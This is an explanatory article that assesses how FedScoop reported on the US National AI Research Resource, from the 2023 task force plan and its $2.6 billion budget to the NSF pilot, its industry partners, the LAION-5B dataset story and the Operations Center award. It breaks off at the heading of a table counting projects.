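# FedScoop's coverage of the National AI Research Resource pilot

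## The task force plan of 2023 and how FedScoop reported it

FedScoop is an online trade publication about technology in the United States federal government. Its publisher is Scoop News Group, a Washington media company, and its main readers are the officials who buy and run government systems and the contractors who sell to them. It carries advertising and sponsored articles, and it runs conferences where officials speak. One of its listing pages shows *Andrew Moore*, a "Sponsored" article from November 2020, below two ordinary news stories. The article is about the views of Moore, then an executive at Google Cloud, who later joined the federal task force that planned the National AI Research Resource. Google Cloud apparently sponsored the article and was also a likely supplier to the programme, which FedScoop was covering, though this is not evidence that the reporting was slanted.

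The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared pool of computing power, data, software, AI models and training for researchers and educators. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, launched a pilot in January 2024. The plan for it dates from a year earlier, and FedScoop had already been covering the planners for some time.

The pool is meant to fix a shortage of compute, or processing time on supercomputers or cloud servers, which is the most expensive input to much AI research. In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force collected published estimates of what it cost to train language models of different sizes. A model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) cost about $50,000, one with 340 million about $200,000,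 and one with 1.5 billion about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Few university grants could cover training at that scale, and the public machines were already full. The task force looked at one agency's computing centres, which had about 19,000 users, and estimated that they were oversubscribed by about 125 percent. It concluded that the resources for leading AI research had become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories, and that academic talent was moving there too.

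### From the 2020 Act to the interim report

Congress took up the problem in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. The Act required NSF to set up a task force, in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), but did not create the NAIRR itself. The task force had to judge whether such a resource was feasible and advisable and draw up a roadmap for it.

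Going beyond a roadmap would normally take two further kinds of law. An authorization creates a programme and may cap its spending, but provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, usually a year at a time, though Congress may never pass one for a programme it has authorized. An agency can also start small with funds it already has. NSF paid for its share of the later pilot this way, according to the science-policy news service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

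OSTP and NSF announced the task force on 10 June 2021, in the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021). Its twelve members came in equal numbers from government, academia and private organisations. Besides Moore, they included Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), and Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Some members therefore came from institutions that could expect to supply or use the resource they were designing, which is hard to avoid when so few places have the expertise. Stanford HAI had also published its own plan for a "National Research Cloud", which it described in *Stanford Team Develops Blueprint for National AI Research Resource*. It later remarked that the task force's interim recommendations closely matched that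 plan.

The NAIRR Task Force released those recommendations on 25 May 2022, after seven public meetings, conversations with 39 experts and 84 written responses from the public. It proposed a federated system, in which many separate computing centres and data hosts would keep running their own equipment while users reached all of it through one portal. FedScoop covered the release the same day in *Task force shares its preliminary vision for a National AI Research Resource*. On the press call, Lynne Parker, the OSTP official who co-chaired the task force, said that the resource was for "the research community, primarily academia". She also included startups that already held federal grants through the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programmes.

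In its *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report* (2022), Stanford HAI urged the government to adopt a tighter rule and admit only researchers at US higher education institutions for the first three years. The task force's final list of primary users instead includes universities and colleges, non-profit organisations, federal agencies and their research centres, state, local and Tribal agencies, and the grant-holding startups. Other private-sector researchers could have limited access for work in the public interest. Parker's summary remained accurate because academia kept its priority when time was short, but eligibility was broader than FedScoop had reported in May, and FedScoop did not return to the subject when it covered the final report.

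Privacy was less settled in 2022. Federal agencies hold health, tax and statistical records that would be valuable for research but damaging if they leaked. FedScoop correctly reported that the task force had not yet decided whether to admit such data. It was less exact about the data the task force did want. FedScoop wrote of "establishing a value system", which sounds like ethics, but the interim report describes a "value ecosystem around data", meaning rewards for people who contribute good datasets. FedScoop covered the ethics measures more fully. It reported an ethics review for both resources and research, regular training for users, and a promise from Manish Parashar, the NSF co-chair, to keep monitoring projects after approval.

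By January 2023 the task force had decided to allow sensitive data in a separate zone. It divided the system into NAIRR-Open, for ordinary research and teaching, and NAIRR-Secure, for material such as medical records covered by federal privacy law. Reviewers would approve each project and each person using NAIRR-Secure. Users would sign agreements and work in a monitored setting, and staff would check results before the results left the zone. The task force expected only open data to be ready at first, because the legal work on the rest would take longer.

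The AI Now Institute (2023), a research group critical of the large technology companies, did not think such safeguards were enough. It told the task force that the proposal raised serious ethical and privacy problems, "particularly with the use of government data", and objected more broadly that the NAIRR would entrench corporate control of AI. The final plan partly supports this concern, since it calls for contracts with commercial cloud companies, and FedScoop had reported in November 2021 that representatives of Google and IBM were promoting a hybrid cloud model for the resource. But the plan also allowed for university and government machines, and the agencies would choose suppliers by competition, so how much the companies gained would depend on which suppliers won.

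### The design in the final report

The task force published its final report on 24 January 2023, a few weeks after its December deadline. In October 2022 its members were still deliberating over which agency should house the NAIRR, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022). They chose NSF, though only "by majority opinion".

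As administrative home, NSF would fund and oversee the central operation but would not have full control of the resource. The planners feared that a single agency in full control would bend the resource toward its own mission, so they borrowed an arrangement from the country's shared X-ray and neutron facilities, in which one agency looks after the core and others pay for the equipment around it. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy and decide which resources to bring in. An office of eight to ten federal staff would do the committee's daily work and hire an operating entity, a non-governmental body that would run the portal, write the rules for users, allocate computing time and support researchers. Most of the hardware would stay with the "resource providers", which were university centres, federal laboratories and companies.

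Under the plan, researchers would get computing through credits. A teacher who needed about $1,000 worth of computing for a one-semester class would fill in a short form and hear back within two weeks. A panel would review large research projects every quarter. Agencies could also attach credits to the grants they already made.

The task force wanted the mix of machines to meet the competing needs of many users with modest jobs and a few with enormous ones. It set an opening target of 48 to 60 million hours a year on computing nodes with four graphics processors each. That would give 50,000 people about 1,000 hours apiece, or give 25,000 people the same and leave enough for up to 40 teams a year to attempt a problem on the scale of GPT-3. Capacity would then triple. The task force also wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters.

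The plan had four phases. In the first, which would last a year, Congress would authorize and fund the resource, and the agencies would select the operating entity. That entity would then hire staff, write its policies and connect the first providers. Initial service would begin within nine months of the entity's selection, or 21 months from the start, and steady operation would begin by the fourth year.

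Because 21 months is a long wait in this field, the task force added the option of opening a pilot at once. The government would give AI researchers time on existing public computers and pay the providers extra for the added use. The pilot would run during construction of the permanent system and wind down when that system took over in the second year.

*National AI Task Force seeks $2.6B from Congress for research and development*, FedScoop's story on the final report, is short and leaves out most of this design. FedScoop reported that a single agency would be the administrative home but did not name NSF. It said the steering committee would oversee operations, which blurs the committee's strategic role, and it did not mention the operating entity. It mentioned four phases but gave no dates, while Federal News Network, a competitor, reported that the first service could be 21 months away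 if the funding came through. In hindsight, the most consequential omission was the pilot, which takes up a single box in a long report and became the part that NSF built first.

### What the $2.6 billion would buy

FedScoop focused mostly on the plan's funding and made an error in reporting it. It correctly reported a total of $2.6 billion over six years, of which $2.25 billion would come through the budgets of several agencies. But it then said the task force wanted "an additional $750 million investment every two years" to keep the resource up to date, which a reader would wrongly take as a sum on top of the $2.25 billion.

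It is the same money. The year-by-year budget in the final report runs as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resource providers | 375 | 375 | 2,250 |
| Operating entity | 70 | 60 | 370 |
| Outside evaluation | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 450 | 440 | 2,650 |

The $2.25 billion for providers includes all three rounds, each worth $750 million, or $375 million a year for two years. If the rounds had been extra, the providers alone would have cost $4.5 billion and the whole plan about $4.9 billion. FedScoop put the whole plan at $2.6 billion, which leaves about $350 million after the $2.25 billion, less than half of one round.

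The slip is easy to understand. In the report's summary, the task force gave the $2.25 billion and soon afterwards wrote of "a new $750 million investment" every two years. "New" there means the next round of purchases, as the budget chapter makes clear some forty pages later, but someone working quickly from the summary could well read it as additional money.

The remaining $350 million or so is the cost of running the resource. In the summary, the task force estimated that the operating entity would cost $55 to $65 million a year, or $330 to $390 million over six years. The table's figure of $370 million falls within that range. Evaluation adds $30 million. The exact total is $2.65 billion, which the task force printed as "~$2.6B".

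The plan funds providers in rounds because AI hardware ages quickly. Each round was to fund at least six providers for six years, with no award above $200 million. Of an award that size, about $90 million would buy equipment and $110 million would pay for staff, power and maintenance. After three rounds the NAIRR would have at least 18 providers, and about a third of its resources could then be replaced every two years. Spending would therefore continue after year six. A fourth round, in years seven and eight, would be additional to the $2.25 billion, and FedScoop's word fits only in that sense.

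It is harder to say whether $2.25 billion was enough. The task force estimated that every 1,000 users would require about $53 million, based on one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021 plus an allowance for unmet demand. At that rate, the money would serve about 42,000 people, but the plan's full capacity was meant for as many as 150,000. The budget could cover that many only if computing became much cheaper or the average user needed much less of it than before. Prices for a given amount of computing tend to fall, but researchers' needs had been growing too, and the task force expected the AI community to keep expanding rapidly.

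FedScoop's headline also described the task force as seeking the money from Congress, which is fair shorthand, though an advisory committee can only recommend. The recommendation was awkward to carry out because the operating entity's budget would go to NSF, while the far larger sum for resource providers would go separately to each participating agency. Congress funds those agencies through several spending bills, so it could fund some agencies' shares of the machines and leave out others. The task force attached a draft authorizing law to its report, and in July 2023 members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR.

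## The pilot's launch, partners and first projects in 2024

While the CREATE AI Act was pending in Congress, President Biden started a smaller version of the NAIRR by executive order. Section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave NSF's director 90 days to launch a pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force" (Federal Register, 2023). Other agencies had 45 days to tell NSF which computers, datasets and models they could contribute, along with the benefits and risks of including them. The order provided no new money, so NSF had to assemble the pilot from existing budgets and partners' contributions.

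NSF gathered possible contributors on 7 November to begin the design. NSF said later workshops would cover guidelines for responsible use of the platform and for the safety of research done on it. Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, told reporters before the launch that the pilot was "initially going to be modest", according to GovCIO Media's *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot in January*.

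The pilot opened on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline and exactly a year after the task force published its final report. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* counted 11 federal agencies and "25 private sector partners". The numbers match NSF's list, but "private sector" is a loose description, since the 25 include non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI and a philanthropic organisation, the Omidyar Network. FedScoop also reported that the task force had suggested running a pilot in parallel with a full buildout, having left out the suggestion of a pilot a year earlier. It did not mention that Congress had funded no buildout, so the pilot would run alone.

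### How the pilot works

NSF divided the pilot into four parts. NAIRR Open provides computing and other resources for research that teams can publish freely. NAIRR Secure, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy co-lead, is for work that needs privacy and security protections. NAIRR Software is for making tools and programs work across the different machines, and NAIRR Classroom covers teaching, training and outreach. Open and Secure carry over the two zones in the task force's plan. NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, gives an example of work planned for Secure, in which Datavant, a health-data company, would help NIH link a collection of clinical records to a collection of medical images while protecting patients' privacy.

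Anyone can use the open datasets and open models on the pilot's website straight away, according to an NSF fact sheet. Researchers must apply for computing time and for access to some companies' models through an API, which lets their own programs send questions to a model and receive the answers. Applicants must work at a US institution, and the rules on which institutions qualify closely follow the task force's list of primary users.

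The first call for proposals closed on 1 March 2024. Taylor (2024), in *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*, an article for AIP's news service, listed the six systems available, all at national laboratories or university computing centres. Applicants could write up to three pages. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", which included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them against attacks. Projects in health care, the environment, infrastructure and education came second. Reviewers considered how well a proposal fitted the theme, whether its method was feasible and whether it needed this kind of machine. They also considered how soon the team could make progress and its experience with advanced computing. Successful teams had about six months to finish, and had to submit two short updates and a final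 report and make all their results open.

In slides for a computing forum that April, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*, Antypas (2024) wrote that a working group oversaw each request from submission to recommendation and a matching committee paired requests with suitable machines. The nine members she thanked all came from public research computing centres and national laboratories.

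The rules eased with the second call in May 2024. Awards now lasted 12 months and reviewers considered new requests every month, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). A slide in Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) shows that by September 2025 researchers could also submit a short description and receive a small, capped amount of computing within two weeks. The task force had wanted a similar fast route for teachers.

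The pilot supplies infrastructure but does not pay for the research. This condition did not change in 2024, and FedScoop's launch story does not mention it. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants should already have funding for the work itself. A professor without a grant could win thousands of hours on a supercomputer and still have no money for a graduate student to use them. Together with the first call's preference for experienced teams, this favoured researchers who were already fairly well established. NSF also wanted to reach others, and Antypas gave FedScoop and other reporters the example of a teacher at a community college, a rural college or a minority-serving institution who obtains AI resources for a class. NAIRR Classroom was the part of the pilot most likely to help that teacher.

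### What the partners contributed

FedScoop was at its most useful on the contributions, for which it drew on details that NSF had supplied to reporters. These are the ones it itemized:

| Contributor | Contribution | Stated value or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Use of the Summit supercomputer | No dollar value |
| NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Datasets | No dollar value |
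| Nvidia | Computing on its DGX platform and other support | $30 million, including $24 million in computing |
| Microsoft | Credits for its Azure cloud, plus access to its models | $20 million in credits |
| OpenAI | Credits for using its models | Up to $1 million, for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Model access or ChatGPT accounts | Up to $250,000, for historically Black colleges and universities and minority-serving institutions |
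| Anthropic | API access to its Claude model | 10 researchers on projects related to climate change |

In April, Antypas's slides added the US Geological Survey and the chip company Groq to the list of partners. FedScoop's story left out some smaller contributions, such as the Department of Agriculture's Census of Agriculture and datasets from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's own research programmes.

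Nvidia and Microsoft pledged a combined $50 million. The task force had wanted $750 million for resource providers every two years. Nvidia's pledge covered two years, according to Nvidia's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. If Microsoft's did too, the two companies were offering about 7 percent of what the task force thought necessary.

That comparison is rough and a little unfair to the pilot. Each $750 million round would have supported its providers for six years, so only about $250 million of the first round would have been spent in the first two years. The two pledges, which total $50 million, are a fifth of that. The $50 million also excludes the government's own machines, which did the work for the first group of projects. But the companies valued their own products, presumably at close to the prices they charge customers, and providing the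 service probably costs them less. On any of these measures, the pilot was much smaller than the plan. FedScoop reported the pledges without a figure for comparison, and its launch story does not mention the task force's $2.6 billion budget.

Nearly all of this was in-kind support, meaning cloud credits, machine time or access to models instead of money. Its main advantage was speed, since NSF could announce the pilot 86 days after the order without waiting for Congress. It also let NSF offer commercial models that no university computing centre had. But NSF could not spend Azure credits on salaries, another company's cloud or a computer that would outlast the credits. Researchers using an API can study a closed model's answers but cannot examine its parameters, which rules out much of the interpretability research that was among the pilot's stated aims.

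OpenAI and Anthropic also earmarked their support for particular subjects or institutions. The earmarks fitted the pilot's aims quite well, since safety was its first priority and climate was among its other themes, but they reduced its freedom to direct support to the best proposals. The pledges that FedScoop described would not cover an eleventh climate researcher with a good use for Claude, or a strong proposal on crop diseases that needed OpenAI's models. It is also awkward that researchers looking for faults in OpenAI's models would depend on the company's safety credits for access, though without the credits some of them might have had no affordable access.

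The companies also stood to gain. Nvidia said it would use insights from researchers on its platform to improve its technology, and students who learn on one company's tools may well keep using them. The AI Now Institute had feared something close to this when it warned that the NAIRR would entrench corporate control. NSF answered that industry did not decide who received support. "They're giving us input, but we stick to the merit of the process," an NSF division director told GovCIO Media. The membership of the allocations working group is consistent with that, but NSF's answer does not fully meet the objection, because the companies had already chosen what to offer and, in some cases, which subjects it was for.

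### LAION-5B and the promised ethics committee

Earlier in January 2024, FedScoop had published an investigation into the data researchers use to train AI. *Child sexual abuse material found on popular dataset shows risks for federal AI research* started from a report released in December 2023 by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studies abuse of the internet. The report examined LAION-5B, an open dataset popular with researchers and makers of image generators.

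LAION-5B has nearly six billion entries, which contain web addresses and descriptions of images. People who want the images have to download them from those addresses. The Stanford researchers used hashing, which identifies known images by a digital fingerprint, to avoid looking at the material. They concluded that anyone who had downloaded the dataset's images, even as late as 2023, had thousands of illegal ones. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, told FedScoop that it had filtered the data before release. It had since taken the dataset down.

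FedScoop then asked federal agencies whether researchers they funded had used it. NSF did not know, because it does not track the datasets its grantees use on particular projects, and it had no plans at the time to issue guidelines on them. The Department of Energy declined to comment. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, said that review boards check the data in its programmes for quality, legality and privacy. Some checking is evidently possible, though it would be much more work at NSF, which funds far more projects.

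FedScoop also found a connection between NSF and the making of the dataset. One author of the paper that introduced LAION-5B was affiliated with the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, an NSF-funded institute at the University of Texas. The institute had described work related to LAION in a blog post, and NSF's public repository listed the paper. The researcher, the institute and the university did not answer FedScoop's questions, and LAION said it had no relationship with NSF. This is good reporting, and FedScoop did not overstate the evidence, which does not show that NSF paid for the dataset or that anyone at the institute held illegal images.

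In response, an NSF spokesperson argued that the NAIRR, once established, would give academics "access to trustworthy resources and tools". The argument has some merit, since a researcher who works with NASA's observations or the Census of Agriculture won't come across abuse images from the open web. But those datasets can't replace LAION-5B for training an image generator, which takes an enormous number of varied pictures with descriptions. To meet that need, the NAIRR would have to build or clean a web-scale collection. Users could also still bring unsafe data to a NAIRR computer.

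The experts FedScoop interviewed suggested more direct remedies. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford analysis, said developers should source images properly and scan them for known abuse material. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted NSF and other funders to require grant recipients to follow a federal risk-management framework. The requirement would apply whether or not the researchers used the NAIRR.

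At the launch a few weeks later, NSF was offering the NAIRR as a source of trustworthy data but had not yet settled how to vet that data. When a reporter asked, Antypas said that there would be a process for datasets that became part of the resource, and that NSF would set up "an external ethics advisory committee" to advise on the standards. The instructions for the first call asked applicants to describe any public datasets they needed and how they planned to use them, which went slightly further than NSF's usual practice. But the published review criteria did not include the safety or origin of the data.

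Experts had already suggested dataset stewardship and ethics review boards to the task force in 2022, according to the White House's *Readout of the Sixth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource NAIRR Task Force* (2022). NSF formed a committee of outsiders with a broader job than the one Antypas had described. Her April slides show a "NAIRR Pilot Advisory Subcommittee" that "advises on pilot policy, ethics and technical issues". It belonged to NSF's existing Advisory Committee for Cyberinfrastructure, which set aside 15 minutes on 11 April 2024 for the subcommittee's "Formation/Charge", according to NSF's *Meeting Agenda ACCI Spring 2024* (2024).

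The best evidence that the subcommittee was formed is the *NSF Advisory Committee letter* (Agerwala, Allen, Alley and colleagues, 2025), an open letter in which former members protested after NSF dissolved 12 advisory committees on 15 April 2025. Six signatories of the letter, published that May, gave the NAIRR pilot subcommittee as their former post, including Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University and Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington. The subcommittee therefore lasted for about a year at most. It is hard to establish what it advised on datasets, partly because NSF removed the dissolved committees' agendas, minutes and records from its website, according to the letter. The NAIRR Pilot's governance page describes a steering committee, a programme office and three working groups, but no ethics body. FedScoop had reported the promise of the committee, but did not mention it in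 its stories on the first projects in May 2024 or the CREATE AI Act a year later.

### The first 35 projects

More than 150 requests came in by the March deadline. NSF had also asked researchers and teachers what they would use a NAIRR for, and about 1,000 people replied. Applying AI to another field was the most common answer, ahead of research on AI itself. One respondent wrote that their university group had barely enough computing "to train the smallest models".

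On 6 May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource pilot* correctly reported that 27 would run on computers that NSF funds and eight on Department of Energy systems, including Summit. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) gives examples. One team planned to use AI and satellite images to map disturbances in permafrost, ground that normally stays frozen all year. Another was developing a foundation model for aquatic sciences, a large model that researchers can adapt to many tasks. A third was working on identifying agricultural pests. Other teams studied the safety of language models or ways to produce synthetic data that protects privacy.

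None of these awards used the cloud credits and model access that had featured heavily in the launch coverage. Those became available with the second call, which opened the same day as the announcement. FedScoop reported that the new call included resources from outside partners, but the same story listed Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors without making clear that the first 35 projects were using only government-supported machines.

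FedScoop did not give the number of applications, which would have shown that fewer than one in four had succeeded. It did report Sethuraman Panchanathan, NSF's director, as saying at a White House event that reviewers had judged 50 projects favourably and that NSF did not yet have the resources to support them all. FedScoop's wording leaves it unclear whether the 50 included the 35 winners. If they did, 15 favourably reviewed projects had not received support. MeriTalk, another publication on federal technology, interviewed Panchanathan that week and reported "another 50 projects" in addition to the 35, which would mean that reviewers had approved about 85 and that more than half of those had no computing resources from the pilot. MeriTalk's version is probably right because it addresses the point explicitly, but neither outlet printed a direct quotation that settles it.

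The pilot was short of computing power within four months of opening. At the event, Panchanathan said the need was great and called for more resources, FedScoop reported. Congress had still not appropriated money for the NAIRR when Antypas gave her talk in April.

In an interview that May, Panchanathan also told FedScoop that NSF could operate the pilot projects for "a year, maybe more". He said that NSF was trying to extend its partnerships but needed more funding to keep going. FedScoop reported these comments in *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot in House* (2025). If the work had lasted only a year from the interview, it would have ended in about May 2025, some eight months before the end of the two years that NSF had announced at the launch. The 2025 story does not mention this difference. The pilot lasted the full two years, and by then it had supported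 more than 600 research teams, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

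## The pilot under the Trump administration, 2025 and 2026

President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, including the instruction that had created the pilot. He signed a second order that month, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to FedScoop, it directed officials to revise or rescind work stemming from the Biden order, potentially including the pilot.

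The rescission did little harm because the pilot had never depended on Biden's order for money or legal authority. NSF had paid for its share from existing funds, and its general authority to support science comes from a 1950 act of Congress, which a president cannot rescind. The second order was the greater risk because it gave officials a reason to decide the pilot should stop, but it seems nobody did.

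An NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop in spring 2025 that the pilot was still in effect, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot*. Citing the pilot's website, the story reported more than 340 research projects in 40 states and Washington, D.C., with resources from 14 government agencies and 26 outside partners. The number of agencies matches NSF's later list, which names 13 agencies besides NSF.

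FedScoop did not explain why the pilot could continue after the order ended, or report whether anyone had reviewed it. Its claim that legislation was "needed to continue that work" proved too strong. NSF continued the work without the CREATE AI Act, and about five months later invited proposals for a body to run the NAIRR over the longer term.

NSF repeated its commitment in its budget request for fiscal year 2026. In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it promised to keep supporting the pilot as a "proof of concept for a potential fully operational NAIRR". Trump's second order might have ended the pilot, but NSF was by then using it to defend the pilot, citing it in the chapter as the vision for the agency's AI work.

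### From wider access to American leadership

In 2024 NSF justified the pilot largely by pointing to people who lacked access to AI resources. One of Antypas's slides that April included the phrase "empowering a diverse set of users". Late that year, in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, NSF hoped for a research ecosystem in which ideas from "a diverse pool of talent" could thrive.

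NSF kept using this language for some months after the change of president. When the cloud company Voltage Park joined the pilot in mid-2025, NSF still wrote of "a more inclusive and impactful AI research ecosystem", though it put national competitiveness first.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to NSF, the plan stressed sustained operations at the NAIRR and broader access to AI resources for researchers. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* adds that the plan called for the NAIRR to keep building partnerships between government and industry, though the article misdates the plan to July 2026. The plan gave NSF a current presidential policy to cite in place of the rescinded order, and NSF has cited it repeatedly since. NSF also began to describe the future NAIRR as "lean", which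 would have been a poor description of the task force's $2.6 billion plan.

By 2026 national leadership had become the main argument for the pilot. In its update on the first two years, NSF wrote of keeping the United States competitive "in the global AI race" and helping startups and small businesses turn research into products. The official goals had also changed, with workforce growth replacing diversity and the other three staying close to the originals. The task force's four goals in 2023 were to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. NSF now lists faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, more capacity, and "AI interpretability, security and trust".

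The programme seems to have changed less than the arguments made for it. NAIRR Secure and NAIRR Classroom kept their names, while NAIRR Open became "NAIRR for Research" and NAIRR Software became "NAIRR Data and Models". NAIRR Classroom still aims to reach "new and nontraditional" communities. NSF's list of contributions still includes OpenAI's support for historically Black colleges and Anthropic's for climate research. The list is only modest evidence of continuity, however, because NSF has not kept it up to date; in 2026 NSF still described the 2022 Census of Agriculture there as "forthcoming".

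More renaming may follow. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to use the term "super intelligence". NSF says on its *Super Intelligence* page that it is updating its communications to comply, but the page still lists the pilot under its old name, "National AI Research Resource Pilot".

### Cuts to the rest of NSF

The administration supported the NAIRR while proposing to shrink NSF, which runs it, by more than half. The request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut NSF's main research account by $4.2 billion, or 58.4 percent, and its education account by 75.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress rejected these cuts and gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than the year before, the Association of American Universities reported.

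In April 2026 the administration again proposed cutting NSF's budget, requesting $3.96 billion in ordinary annual funding in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Both requests kept AI funding out of the cuts, at $655.23 million, slightly more than the $635.65 million in NSF's plan for 2024. That is about a sixth of the ordinary funding requested for 2027, compared with 7.5 percent of the budget Congress passed for 2026.

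The steady total for AI did not guarantee the NAIRR's share. In the 2026 request, AI funding for the computing directorate, which houses the NAIRR, would fall 17 percent from its 2024 level, from $342 million to $285 million. The biology directorate's AI funding would rise from $20 million to $50 million, and the geosciences would also gain. NSF gave no separate figure for the NAIRR in that chapter.

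Cuts elsewhere could also hurt the pilot indirectly, because its users rely on other grants, often from NSF, to pay for their research. In April 2025, NSF began a mass termination of grants that the Department of Government Efficiency had judged too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Government Executive. Some of these grants funded work on AI, including deepfake detection.

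The terminations also give some weight to a concern that Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, raised in Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*. She did not object to public funding, but she wanted safeguards to keep research independent of governments as well as companies. There is no sign so far that political preferences have influenced who gets time through the pilot. But NSF dissolved the pilot's outside advisory subcommittee in April 2025, leaving one fewer group that could notice such influence.

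### From pilot to operations center

The pilot kept attracting partners during this period, and by September 2025 it had 28 outside partners, three more than at its launch. Voltage Park promised one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to run about 114 of them continuously for a year. The task force's opening target works out to 192 to 240 million chip-hours a year, so the promised hours are about half of one percent of that, though the H100 is probably faster than the chips the planners had in mind.

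The pilot was due to end in January 2026. On 2 September 2025, in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, NSF invited proposals for the NAIRR Operations Center, which would take over from the pilot. Full proposals were not due until 4 February 2026, so the pilot had to run past its planned end while NSF chose a proposal.

On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that it had chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center, at the University of California San Diego, to lead the Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, at the University of Texas at Austin. Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego centre, will also direct the Operations Center, and NSF's rules require him to spend more than half of his time on it.

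NSF's solicitation offered a single award of up to $35 million in total, for up to five years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an article on the San Diego centre's website, also gives the award as $35 million over five years. Tech Brew wrongly reported that NSF planned to spend "$35 million annually for up to five years", which would come to $175 million. Spread over five years, $35 million averages $7 million a year, whereas the task force had estimated $55 to $65 million a year for the equivalent body. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because teams with separate NSF funding will continue to carry out the pilot's day-to-day functions at first.

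The Operations Center will build and run a single national portal for the NAIRR. It will also provide training and support, and coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data. The Texas centre will build the portal on software it already uses to give researchers access to its own and other systems. A forum of users will elect its own chair and board, so researchers will have a formal way to complain about the service.

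During its first two years, the Operations Center must also plan how to absorb the work of the existing pilot teams. NSF will then review the center's performance, and may later renew the award for another five years if money is available. NSF has committed itself to less than the "permanent" place in its research infrastructure that Government Executive describes for the NAIRR. Continued funding depends on the agency's priorities, the center's performance and future budgets, and no law yet requires the NAIRR to exist.

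Both winning universities had a member on the task force that designed the NAIRR: Michael Norman of UC San Diego and Dan Stanzione, who still runs the Texas centre. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because NSF held an open competition and the award came more than three years after the plan.

FedScoop does not seem to have covered any of this. A search found no FedScoop story on the Operations Center, and the newest item on its NAIRR page in November 2026 was from June. MeriTalk and Government Executive covered the award.

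### Where the computing will come from

NSF will not pay the Operations Center to buy or run the machines that researchers use, or to hold competitions for new ones. Without the $2.25 billion that the task force wanted for providers, the center will have to rely on what other NSF programmes, agencies and companies supply.

Some of this supply is short-term. Two extra grants worth just under $4 million fund Bridges-2, one of the pilot's NSF-funded supercomputers, until 30 September 2027, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which operates it. NSF is building its Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which will have larger machines, at the Texas centre. Stanzione told Bruch that the facility would provide the computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR users will need for large-scale work, though it will also serve other fields of science.

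NSF is also trying to get states and companies to buy computers. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, with up to ten hubs at first and no more than one per state or region. Universities, state governments, companies and philanthropists in each region would pool their money to build and run computers for local researchers and students. NSF would pay for coordination, technical staff and teacher training. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, said the partners could reach a scale that no federal program "could achieve alone".

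This reverses the task force's approach, in which federal agencies would have paid for the machines. It could produce more computing for each federal dollar, since $100 million spread over ten hubs is only $10 million each, which would not buy much hardware. But it favours regions that already have rich universities, willing companies or a state government with spare money, and the NAIRR was meant to help researchers who lacked those advantages. NSF encourages the hubs to share capacity through the NAIRR but does not appear to require it. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026, according to NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), so it is too early to know who will take part.

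StateScoop, FedScoop's sister publication on state government, covered the programme in *NSF announces $100M grant program for state, regional AI infrastructure hubs*. The story does not mention the NAIRR, and it calls NSF's contribution a "capital investment", which could lead readers to think NSF was buying the computers.

### Counting projects and students

The pilot has grown quickly by NSF's count:

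| Date | Source | Total since launch |
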